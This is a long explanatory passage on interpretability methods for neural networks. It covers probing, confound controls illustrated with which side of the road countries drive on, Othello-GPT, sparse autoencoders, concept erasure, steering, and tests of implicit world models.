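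Accuracy also doesn't show how many examples a probe needs. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) count the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. With 100 labels, for example, the sender could transmit the first 20 at one bit each, train a probe on them, and use its predictions to compress the next 30. A label to which the probe gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits. The sender would then train a probe on all 50 labels sent so far and use it to compress the rest.

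| Labels | Concept easy to extract | Concept hard to extract |
|---|---|---|
| First 20 | 20 bits | 20 bits |
| Next 30 | 15.4 bits (p = 0.7) | 25.9 bits (p = 0.55) |
| Last 50 | 7.6 bits (p = 0.9) | 7.6 bits (p = 0.9) |
| Total | 43 bits | 53.5 bits |

The second probe needs more examples to become as good as the first. Random labels would take about 100 bits to encode, because nothing learned from one label helps to predict the next.

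In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a related measure of how fully a representation determines a concept. They trained linear probes on 27 pairs of contrasting words, such as male and female or English and French, in three Pythia language models. They then computed the entropy of each probe's prediction, −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p), where p is the probability the probe gives to one of the two answers. The entropy is 1 bit when both answers are equally probable, 0.14 bits when one has a probability of 98%, and 0 when one has a probability of 100%. For most concepts, it was 0.1 to 0.3 bits in the model with 70 million parameters and less than 0.15 bits in the models with 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion.

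Liu and colleagues conclude that the larger models' representations almost determine these concepts. However, the measure depends on how confident the probe is, not on whether it is right. A probe that gave a 98% probability to left-hand traffic in the United States would also leave only 0.14 bits of uncertainty. Voita and Titov's measure would assign 5.6 bits to that mistake. The larger models also have longer activation vectors, which make it easier for a probe to separate a small set of training words and become overconfident. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions more generally that measures of information do not establish what causes a model's behaviour.

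### Probing countries for "drives on the left"

Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model's representation of a country includes which side of the road people drive on. They could write sentences that name a country without mentioning traffic, such as "My cousin moved to Kenya." They would then save the activations at the country's name and train a probe to predict "left" or "right" from them.

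The training set and the test set must not share any countries. Otherwise a probe could reach nearly 100% accuracy on new sentences about countries it was trained on, even if the researchers had assigned each country's label by tossing a coin.

That still leaves the problem that most places where traffic keeps left were once under British rule. Suppose the 160 countries divide as follows:

| | Traffic keeps left | Traffic keeps right |
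|---|---|---|
| Once under British rule | 45, including India and Kenya | 15, including the United States and Nigeria |
| Not under British rule | 10, including Japan and Thailand | 90, including France and Brazil |

A probe that detected only British rule would classify 45 + 90 = 135 countries correctly, or 84%. Always answering "right" would score 66%. The 84% could look like good evidence that the model has a concept of driving side. A control with random labels would not reveal the mistake, because British rule is a real property that the model may well encode.

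The 25 exceptions distinguish the two explanations, because a probe for British rule would get all of them wrong while a probe for driving side would get them right. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) likewise argues that researchers cannot test whether a text's sentiment and topic vary independently unless they observe one changing without the other.

If the training set contains no exceptions, "once British" and "drives on the left" fit it equally well. The probe will tend to learn whichever property is easier to read from the activations, so getting Japan wrong would not show that the activations lack the driving side. A fairer design puts 13 of the exceptions into training and gives the four groups in the table equal weight. British rule then no longer predicts the driving side in the training set, and the researchers can test the probe on the other 12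 exceptions. Random guessing would get at least 10 of them right about 2% of the time.

British rule is only one rival explanation. The probe might also be detecting region, since left-hand traffic is common in southern Africa and South Asia. To check this, the researchers could train the probe without one whole region, then test it on that region. They should also train probes on an untrained network with the same design, and test whether the direction they find predicts other properties. According to *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026), the ideal subspace for a concept represents only that concept.

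Countries that changed their driving side provide a stricter test. Sweden switched from left to right in 1967, and Samoa from right to left in 2009. The researchers could compare "In 1960 she moved to Sweden" with "In 1975 she moved to Sweden", and do the same for Samoa with years before and after 2009. Both sentences in a pair name the same country, so its region and colonial history can't explain a difference in the probe's output. A probe that responded only to later dates would fail, because the correct answer changes in opposite directions in the two countries.

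A well-designed probe could fail even if the model has learned which side each country drives on, because the model might retrieve the side only when the text makes it relevant. Researchers should therefore also probe sentences about driving in each country, at a point after the traffic is mentioned. The model might also have memorised each country's side separately, with no shared direction in its activations. It could then answer questions about Thailand correctly, but a probe trained on other countries would not generalise to Thailand.

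### Why black and white failed in Othello

A probe can also fail because the researchers chose the wrong distinction, as in the earlier example from Othello. The players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs flips them to their own colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million randomly generated games, each recorded as a list of the squares the players chose. The model never received the board or the rules, but its preferred next move was legal more than 99.9% of the time.

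Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square of the board as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of the squares. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified as few as 1.7%, but roughly a quarter when applied to an untrained network. Training had evidently given the model a representation of the board, apparently in a form that a linear probe could not decode.

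The researchers edited this representation to test whether the model used it. They picked a disc in a game and adjusted the model's activations until the larger probe classified it as the opposite colour. They then let the remaining layers run and compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The edit reduced the average number of errors, counting both missing and illegal moves, from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game could produce, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so the model could not have been recalling those positions from its training games.

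*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that a model trained on Othello games encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, so linear probes for "mine" and "yours" succeed where linear probes for "black" and "white" fail.

A calculation shows why linear probes for colour could not work. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's.

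| Turn | Disc | t | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black's | Black | 1 | 1 |
| Black's | White | 1 | −1 |
| White's | Black | −1 | −1 |
| White's | White | −1 | 1 |

A linear probe for black needs a score αm + βt + c that is positive for both black discs and negative for both white ones. The scores for the two black discs add up to 2c, and so do the scores for the two white discs, so c would have to be both positive and negative. No linear probe can therefore detect black, but a probe with a hidden layer can combine m and t to recover the colour.

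This also explains why the probes for colour were still right most of the time. On average, about 47% of the squares in a game are empty. A probe that recognised the empty squares and guessed the colour of each disc would be right roughly 73% of the time (47% plus half of the remaining 53%).

Nanda and colleagues then edited the model's representation of the board by adding or subtracting the direction for "mine" and "yours". This changed the model's predicted moves about as reliably as the earlier method did, which supports their account of what the model encodes.

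Engineers could make the same mistake with a driving model that encodes whether a lane runs in the car's own direction. A linear probe for "this lane is on the left" might do poorly across a mixture of British and French roads, even though the model could work out the answer by combining the lane's direction with the local convention. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* compares such cases to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

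### When the probe is right and the answer is wrong

In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) compared what probes could find with what models answered. They used a driving simulator to make sets of images that were identical except for one detail, such as whether a pedestrian walked on the left or right side of the road. They tested six vision-language models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on a car's computer. The test images came from a simulated town that the probes had not trained on.

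Theodoridis and colleagues trained probes throughout each model's visual encoder and language model. They first averaged the vectors for all the patches of an image, which discards where things are. For questions about left and right, they also tried separate averages for the left and right parts. They scored the probes by

(accuracy − chance)/(1 − chance),

so 88% on a question with two answers counts as 76%. The table describes their results for objects close to the camera.

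| Concept | Probe on one average | Probe on separate left and right averages |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a pedestrian is present | Almost perfect from the middle of the encoder | Not needed |
| Side of the road the pedestrian is on | Up to 76% in the best encoder | Almost perfect in the encoder |
| Which of a truck's indicators is flashing | Near 0% in the encoder, then a jump from about 10% to 90% inside the language model | Up to 85% in the encoder |
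| Which way a pedestrian is walking | Low throughout | Partly readable in some encoders, then weaker |

The result for the indicators depended heavily on where researchers put the probe. The encoder kept enough of the image's layout for the language model to work out which indicator was on, but the answer became easy to read from a single average only after a few layers of the language model had processed the question. A researcher who tested only the encoder's average would have concluded that the model lacked the distinction.

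To compare probes with the models' answers, Theodoridis and colleagues trained new probes on the last layer's vector for the last token, which the model uses to produce its answer. They call it a perceptual failure when both the probe and the model are wrong, and a cognitive failure when the probe is right but the model is wrong. CLIP-blind pairs, which the encoder represents almost identically, are a likely source of perceptual failures. In an example of cognitive failure, InternVL3.5 answered the question about the indicators at close to chance from 5 metres away, although the probe was almost perfect.

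The last layer is a good place to test for a concept with a linear probe because only a linear step remains between that layer and the model's choice of word. If no linear probe could find the information there, it cannot affect the answer. Information that a linear probe cannot find in an earlier layer might still affect the answer, because a later layer might turn it into a linear form.

However, the two labels do not always identify what needs repair. At short distances, the encoder of one model, Ovis2.5, held a good deal of information about which way things faced, but the language model did not carry it through to the last token. This counts as a perceptual failure under Theodoridis and colleagues' definition. They suggest that a better visual encoder might fix such failures, but it might not help in this case.

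The probes detected nearby pedestrians almost perfectly but were less accurate from 30 to 50 metres, and most of that loss occurred in the encoder. The model fine-tuned for driving showed the same patterns as the others. On real photographs of pedestrians about 5 metres away, the probes for presence were 82–98% accurate, but Theodoridis and colleagues had no matching real photographs for the side of the road.

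### When an untrained network scores as well

*FactoryBench* (2026) shows how an apparent cognitive failure can have a more mundane explanation. It tests whether language models understand sensor readings from robot arms. In one part of the study, the researchers gave recordings to Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and asked whether the robot had a fault and, if so, which of six faults it was. They also trained probes on the model's activations to answer the same two questions.

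| Source of the answer | Fault or no fault | Which of six faults |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| The model's own answer | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Probe on the trained model | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Probe on an untrained copy | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Probe on simple statistics of the readings | 0.83 | 0.30 |

The model labelled every robot faulty, but only about 38% were. A probe could identify the faulty ones from the model's activations, but that information was already in the sensor readings, and the model's layers had passed it on. A probe on a network with random weights did just as well, and so did one that used only figures such as the mean and maximum of each sensor. Without these two comparisons, the first three rows would suggest that the model had learned to distinguish faulty robots but that its answers didn't reflect this. The test with shuffled labels didn't reveal the problem,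 as the probe passed it with a selectivity of 0.34.

*FactoryBench* accurately describes the first result as a failure to read out information that is present, but the result gives no reason to think that training taught the model a concept of a fault. The 46-point gap between the probe and the model's answer is also misleading, because always answering "no fault" without using the readings would score about 0.62, only 21 points below the probe.

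For the type of fault, the results from the trained and untrained networks again differed by much less than the margin of error. In both tasks, and in the traffic scenes, the probes also had an advantage over the model because they had trained on labelled examples, while the model had to answer without any. A cognitive failure may therefore mean only that the model has not learned which of its many internal distinctions the question refers to.

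### A planner that did not register cyclists

Probes usually leave the model's behaviour unchanged. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) instead built a concept classifier into a self-driving car's planner and drove the car with it. The planner scores 146 possible paths and takes the best one. To make their version, CW-Net, they replaced the planner's final scoring layer with a classifier for concepts such as "close to cyclist", followed by a new layer that scored paths from the concept values alone. They froze the rest of the network.

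On a test track, the car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, but the probability for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The safety driver noticed this and began to engage self-driving mode at lower speeds. A later analysis showed that the planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and that a separate set of hand-written rules had stopped the car. Someone who watched only the car would have wrongly concluded that the planner had the concept of being close to a cyclist.

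Kenny and colleagues trace the failure to the planner's input, which lacked suitable features for cyclists, although the car's perception system had detected the cyclist. Elsewhere they suggest that the training data may have included too few cyclists, or that the loss did not compensate well enough for rare concepts. These explanations call for different repairs, because adding training scenes would not help much if the planner's input could not indicate that a cyclist was there.

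The planner had not separated several other concepts either. Averaged over all concepts, the classifier found 77% of the cases it should have found, but only 23% of its detections were correct. Kenny and colleagues argue that it is useful to know which concepts a planner has not separated, because one that had not separated red lights from green ones would therefore fail to stop. The argument is stronger for CW-Net than for an ordinary probe, since all of CW-Net's decisions pass through the concept values. But the car drove almost exactly as well as before, with less than 1% difference on any measure, even though many concepts were inaccurate. The concept values probably carry other information about the paths, as in the earlier example of leakage through "wet road" and "dry road".

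### Searching a dictionary of directions

Kenny and colleagues had to decide in advance that cyclists mattered. A sparse autoencoder needs no list of concepts. It turns an activation vector h into a longer list of numbers f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds h from them:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁) and ĥ = W₂f + b₂.

Training minimises the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus λ times the sum of the entries of f. Each column of W₂ is a direction in the model's activation space, and together the columns form the dictionary. Researchers look at the inputs that activate each entry of f and try to name what those inputs have in common.

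A dictionary can lack an entry for a concept that the model has. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports a clear case from applying sparse autoencoders to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list all the boroughs of London and name streets in many of them, but the researchers found entries for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest dictionary, which had 34 million entries.

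Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. Templeton and colleagues compared how often chemical elements, cities, animals and foods occurred in the training text with whether each had its own entry. A concept was likely to have an entry if its frequency was above roughly one divided by the number of working entries. About 65% of the 34 million entries never activated, which leaves about 12 million. By this rule, a concept that occurs less than once in 12 million tokens would probably have no entry. One that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working entries.

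A concept without its own dictionary entry may still be represented by a combination of other entries. For example, the dictionary might represent a borough through entries for London, local government and a nearby park. A search for a single entry would miss the borough, although the rebuilt activations would still contain the information.

A search can also miss common concepts. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found entries that seemed to detect words starting with a particular letter but unexpectedly did not activate for some of those words. For example, an entry for words starting with S might not activate for "short" because a separate entry for "short" activates instead.

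The penalty on f encourages this. Suppose a model represents Japan as a + b, where a is a direction for "drives on the left", b is a direction for "Japan", and the two are perpendicular with length 1. Using separate entries for a and b adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. A single entry that points along a + b rebuilds the same vector and adds only √2, or about 1.41. The dictionary with the lower penalty therefore has a "drives on the left" entry that activates for Kenya but not for Japan. A researcher might conclude that the model was wrong about Japan, even though a linear probe would find direction a for both countries. Chanin and colleagues report that changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary did not solve the problem.

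*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports that changing one concept through a sparse autoencoder often also changes other concepts that should be independent of it.

### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

If a researcher already knows which concept to look for, a plain probe is usually the better tool. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared plain probes with probes trained on dictionary entries, using 113 classification datasets. They chose conditions in which a good dictionary should help, such as very few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. The dictionary probes sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results.

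A team at Google DeepMind reached a similar result when it tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, 2025). Linear probes on the raw activations worked almost perfectly, even on new kinds of request, while probes limited to a few entries from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary did clearly worse. As a result, the team made sparse autoencoders a lower research priority.

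Liu and colleagues argue that part of the problem is the design of sparse autoencoders. Their alternative drops the ReLU and applies the sparsity penalty to an approximation of each concept's probability. On the 27 word pairs, its best-matching features correlated at about 0.70–0.80 with the scores of supervised linear probes, compared with about 0.60–0.70 for sparse autoencoders. The comparison may favour the new method, because a ReLU sets many values to zero, which makes a linear score harder to match. On the same 113 datasets, with 4 to 128 training examples, the new method often did better, but the differences were not statistically significant.

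These comparisons all start with a concept that someone has already named. The main reason to build a dictionary is to find concepts that nobody has thought of, and the comparisons give little evidence of how well a dictionary works for this.

### Does a complete list exist?

Anyone who searches a dictionary for a missing concept assumes that the model has a definite list of features and that a large enough dictionary would contain them all. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) question this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They found that larger dictionaries contained some information that smaller ones had missed, but many of the larger dictionaries' entries were only finer versions of entries in the smaller ones. They then trained a second autoencoder on the entries themselves, and it broke an entry for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany"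 and "famous person". Neither the whole entry nor its parts are obviously the model's real units.

Some features may not be separate directions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and use it for calculations such as "two days after Monday". A dictionary could cover the days with seven directions, but a quantity that varies smoothly around a circle has no natural number of directions. If the dictionary covers such a circle with n evenly spaced directions and uses one at a time, it misses up to sin²(180°/n) of the vector's squared length. This is 15% for 8 directions and 1% for 32, and it keeps falling as n grows.

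The driving-side convention has only two values, so a single direction could represent it well. A car's position across the road is continuous, and a dictionary might divide it into 8 entries or 32. Once people name the entries, either set can look like a list of the model's own concepts. The extra entries in a larger dictionary would divide the same range of positions more finely, without revealing a concept the model had seemed to lack.

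## Testing whether a model uses the concept

A probe or a dictionary entry can show that a model encodes left-hand traffic, but not that the encoding affects what the model does. Researchers can test this by altering the activations and checking whether the output changes to match the alteration. They can also test the unaltered model on inputs that a model with the concept would respond to differently from one without it.

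### Erasing a concept

If a model uses a concept, deleting that concept should make the model worse at tasks that depend on it. *Amnesic Probing* trains a linear probe for the concept and removes the part of every activation vector along the probe's direction. It then trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats this until probes do no better than chance. Removing any direction hurts performance somewhat, so the study compares the effect with that of removing the same number of random directions.

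LEACE, which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues introduced in 2023, erases a concept in one step. A linear probe trained with cross-entropy learns nothing from the activations exactly when their average is the same for every value of the concept. LEACE makes those averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For a concept z with two values, it replaces each vector h with

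h′ = h − σ × σᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (σᵀΣ⁻¹σ),

where μ is the average activation vector, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and σ is the covariance of the activations with z.

Suppose a model's vector for a country has two entries, one for left-hand traffic and one for British rule, and the 160 countries divide as in the earlier probing example. Erasing left-hand traffic sets the first entry to 0.34 for every country. It also changes the second entry:

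| Countries | Traffic keeps | British-rule entry before | British-rule entry after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45, including Kenya | Left | 1 | 0.56 |
| 10, including Japan | Left | 0 | −0.44 |
| 15, including the United States | Right | 1 | 1.23 |
| 90, including France | Right | 0 | 0.23 |

LEACE also weakens the British-rule entry, because most countries that drive on the left were once British and the erasure has to make the averages equal. The gap between Kenya and France on that entry shrinks from 1 to about a third. If the model then makes mistakes about driving in Kenya, it may have been relying on British rule.

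The erasure is also incomplete. The four values in the last column all differ, so a later layer could still recover the driving side by treating −0.44 and 0.56 as "left" and 0.23 and 1.23 as "right". A linear layer could not do this reliably, but most networks are not linear. If the model's answers stay the same after the erasure, it may be using the information that remains.

Language models can also hold redundant copies of a concept because they compute a separate vector for every token. Erasing the driving side from the vector for "Kenya" does not remove any copies the model has already passed to later tokens. Researchers can erase the concept at every token and layer, but this increases the side effects.

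### Steering

Steering adds a direction to the activations instead of removing one:

h′ = h + αv,

where v is the direction for the concept and α sets the strength. A common choice for v is the average activation vector for examples with the concept minus the average for examples without it.

Suppose researchers use a steering vector to push a language model towards "right" while it answers questions about Kenya. If the model has a single variable for the driving-side convention, its answers about which way traffic goes round a roundabout and which side drivers overtake on should also change. Its answer about Kenya's capital should stay the same. If the model also changes its answer about which side of the plate the fork goes on, the vector is probably just making the word "right" more likely.

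Steering can fail even when the model uses the concept, because the researchers may have the wrong direction or the model may rely on another copy of the concept. Steering can also work when the model doesn't ordinarily use the concept, because a large α can push the activations to values that no ordinary input produces. In the experiments with small blue circles, steering brought out an ability that ordinary prompts did not.

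### Control vectors in motion forecasting

In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner applied steering to transformers that predict where vehicles and pedestrians will go next. They sorted recorded movements into classes, such as low and high speed or left and right turns. For each pair of opposites, they reduced the differences between the model's activations to one main direction, which they call a control vector.

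Adding the speed vector changed the forecast speeds almost in proportion to the vector's strength. On the Waymo dataset, the correlation was 0.988, or 0.993 when the vector was constructed with the help of a sparse autoencoder. With the autoencoder, a setting of −50 reduced the forecast speeds by about 50%. The method worked less well on the Argoverse 2 dataset. A probe for speed was 75% accurate there, and a straight line explained only 28% of the variation in the speed changes, compared with 95% and 97% on Waymo.

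Taş and Wagner also slowed everything in the Waymo test data to about half its recorded speed. A setting of −50 reduced the average error of the model's best forecast from 3.27 to 1.17 without retraining. But they knew how much they had slowed the traffic, so the test does not show that engineers could find the right setting for an unfamiliar city.

The vectors do not each isolate one concept. The angle between the vector for speed and the vector from "pedestrian" to "vehicle" was 10.9°, so moving one unit along the first moves the activations cos 10.9°, or 0.98 units, along the second. Taş and Wagner expected this, because vehicles usually move faster than pedestrians. But a forecast of faster motion could then come from the model's encoding of speed, of the difference between pedestrians and vehicles, or of both. The vector for direction was also not independent of the vector for speed.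 The angle between them was about 123°, and independent vectors would be 90° apart.

Turning left is also a different concept from driving on the left. A control vector for the driving-side convention would need pairs of similar scenes from left-hand and right-hand roads, matched in speed and road type.

### Good detectors can steer badly

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on 500 concepts in two language models, the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2. A larger language model wrote training texts that expressed each concept. *AXBENCH* measured how well each method detected the concept in new texts and how well it made the model write about the concept while following an unrelated instruction.

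A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, instruction following, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
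| Sparse autoencoder entry, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder entry, chosen by how well it detects | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst ways to steer. This can happen if, for example, a model's activations are (c + n, n), where c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, and n is unrelated noise. A probe can recover c perfectly by subtracting the second number from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). The concept changes only the first number, but steering along the probe's direction also changes the second, which later layers may use for something else. The difference between the average activations with and without the concept is (1, 0), which is the change the concept makes.

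Failing to steer a model with a probe's direction is weak evidence that the model does not use the concept. The detection scores are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. Stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions with every method. Wu and colleagues tested whether steering could introduce a topic, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, so their ranking of methods may not hold for steering that changes a fact about a country.

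### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ only in the distinction being tested. For example, "In 1960 she drove through Sweden, keeping to the ..." should end with "left", and "In 1975 she drove through Sweden, keeping to the ..." should end with "right", because Sweden switched sides in 1967. A model passes only if it completes both sentences correctly, so one that always answers "right" fails.

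The model's probabilities can reveal a distinction that its answers hide. Suppose a model compares Kenya, where traffic keeps left, with neighbouring Ethiopia, where it keeps right:

| Country | Probability of "left" | Probability of "right" | Log-odds of "left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.41 |
| Ethiopia | 0.1 | 0.9 | −2.20 |

The model answers "right" both times, so it fails the pair. But the log-odds differ by 1.79, so something about the countries affects the output. Researchers would need many such pairs to rule out other differences between Kenya and Ethiopia. They should also include questions whose answers do not depend on driving, such as the one about the fork.

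Consistently wrong answers can also be evidence of a concept. *Representation in large language models* compares this to a person who keeps getting lost because their map has north and south reversed, but who is still using the map. A model that always said "left" for Ethiopia and "right" for Kenya would fail every pair, even though it would be distinguishing the two countries.

### When two histories lead to the same place

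Minimal pairs test whether a model separates inputs that differ. A model with a good internal picture of the world should also treat inputs alike when their differences no longer matter. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed a test for both in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. It applies to any world with a finite number of states and fixed rules that determine which moves are allowed in each state and where they lead.

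Earlier studies often checked only whether a model's next move was legal. Vafa and colleagues show that a model can do well on this test without representing the board. Their example is a simplified version of Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns until all the columns are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states.

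The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result in computer science, implies that for any two different states, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. That sequence may be long, so a better test has to check more than the next move.

Consider a small town with eight junctions, where every street runs both ways:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

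A driver who starts at 1 can reach 6 by going east and then south, or south and then east. The same routes are open from 6 either way. If a model allows "east, east" after "east, south" but not after "south, east", it makes a compression error, because it treats one place as two.

Junctions 2 and 3 are different places, but both allow a driver to go west, east or south next. A model could treat them as the same place and still never suggest an illegal next move. The shortest sequences that are legal from 2 but not from 3 have two or three moves:

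- east, east
- south, east, east
- east, south, east

Vafa and colleagues call such a set the boundary between two states. A sequence belongs to the boundary if every step is legal from the first state and every step except the last is legal from the second. A model makes a distinction error if it allows any of these sequences from both states.

The test turns these errors into scores. Let s₁ and s₂ be two histories.

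- Compression precision: when s₁ and s₂ lead to the same state, the score is 1 if the model allows the same continuations after both, and 0 otherwise.
- Distinction recall: when they lead to different states, this is the share of the true boundary that the model allows after s₁ but not after s₂.
- Distinction precision: this is the share of the model's own boundary that is really legal after s₁ but not after s₂.

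Suppose a model correctly separates junctions 2 and 3 using "east, east" and "east, south, east", but allows "south, east, east" from both. Its recall is 2/3. If it also allows "north" from 2 but not from 3, its boundary has three sequences. No street leads north from 2, so only two of the three are correct, and its precision is also 2/3. A model that treated the two junctions as one place would have a recall of 0.

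### The map of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the test to transformers trained on routes between the start and end points of New York taxi rides. Their map of Manhattan has 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets. Each training example contained a starting point, a destination, and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". They trained one model on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with simulated traffic delays, and a third on random routes.

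The models seemed to represent the city well. The first model found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of starting points and destinations. The models did much worse on the new scores. A sequence counted as allowed only if the model gave every move in it a probability above 1%.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe for current junction | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
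|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | Nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | Nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The model trained on random routes almost always separated different states, but half the time it failed to treat two histories as equivalent when they led to the same state. Its score on this second test, called compression, was 100% when Vafa and colleagues looked only one move ahead.

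Compression precision is a strict measure. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations for each comparison and counted a single disagreement as failure. If each continuation had a 2.3% chance of disagreeing, independently of the others, a model would pass only half the comparisons. With 10 samples, it would pass about 79%. But they report that the number of samples made little difference, so rare chance disagreements probably do not explain the failures.

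The errors mattered when the researchers forced the models to take detours. At each turn, the researchers replaced the model's choice, with a set probability, with the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability. When the chance of replacement was 1%, the share of valid routes from the model trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to 66%, and at 10% it fell to 6%. The model trained on random routes still completed 51% of its trips when the chance was 75%.

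Models trained on Othello showed a similar contrast. Compression precision was 0.98 for a model trained on random games and 0.00 for one trained on championship games, although the two had scored about equally on older tests. Random games and random routes reach states that skilled players and sensible drivers avoid, so predicting them depends more on tracking the current state. Larger language models also did poorly when tested on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle with a single answer, but its compression precision was 0.21.

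The same test would suit a driving model with a memory. The model should treat the same manoeuvres as allowed after two trips that reach the same lane in Kent, one by ferry and one through the Channel Tunnel. If the trips end on similar empty lanes in Kent and Normandy, the allowed manoeuvres should differ, because traffic keeps left in England and right in France.

### Which inputs a model treats alike in a new task

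A model may track a state for the task it was trained on but ignore that state when learning something new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with an inductive-bias probe, which shows how a model generalises from a few examples when several rules would fit them.

Suppose researchers fine-tune a language model to label Kenya and India "1" and France and Brazil "0". The label "1" could stand for left-hand traffic or for past British rule. If the model then labels Japan "1" and the United States "0", it has grouped the countries by driving side. The opposite answers would suggest that it grouped them by past British rule. One trial could be a coincidence, so the researchers would repeat it with different labels and countries.

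In tests with games, Vafa and colleagues assigned each state a random label, fine-tuned a copy of the model on 100 examples, and recorded its predictions for new inputs. They did this 100 times. One score, R-IB, measures how often the model gives the same prediction for two inputs in the same state. The other, D-IB, measures how often it gives different predictions for inputs in different states. Because the labels are random, even an ideal model would give two different states the same label half the time. The researchers therefore rescaled the scores so that a perfect model scores 1 and a model with no relevant information scores 0.

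For a transformer trained on Othello, R-IB was 0.703 and D-IB was 0.624. An untrained transformer scored 0.708 and 0.843, so learning to play had not made the model more likely to use the board in new tasks. This is compatible with the experiments in which editing Othello-GPT's internal board changed its moves, because a model can use the board to choose a move without relying on it when it learns an unrelated labelling.

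The models were also more likely to mistakenly give different boards the same prediction if those boards allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to draw the board, it often drew the wrong one, but the board it drew allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The model had been trained to choose legal moves, and it kept the distinctions between boards that affected which moves were legal.

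### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and r is the distance between them.

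The transformer predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers used software to search for a formula that matched its predictions, they found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same search found the correct law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. The transformer had evidently learned to predict orbits without a general concept of gravitational force that it could apply to a new task.

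In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of this failure to how the model received positions. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, so before training the tokens carried no information about which bins were close together. Even after training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the token vectors with an R² of only 0.86. A model cannot work out distances or forces without accurate positions.

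Liu and colleagues therefore trained new models on the coordinates themselves and added noise so that small prediction errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions each model could see.

| Past positions available | Probe for force (R²) | Probe for the shape of the orbit (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

The model given 100 past positions seemed to fit an ellipse to them and continue it, much as the astronomer Kepler described orbits. Two positions were too few to fit an ellipse, and the model given only those encoded the force in its activations instead. The model with the longer history predicted orbits more accurately, so prediction accuracy did not show how well a model had learned the law.

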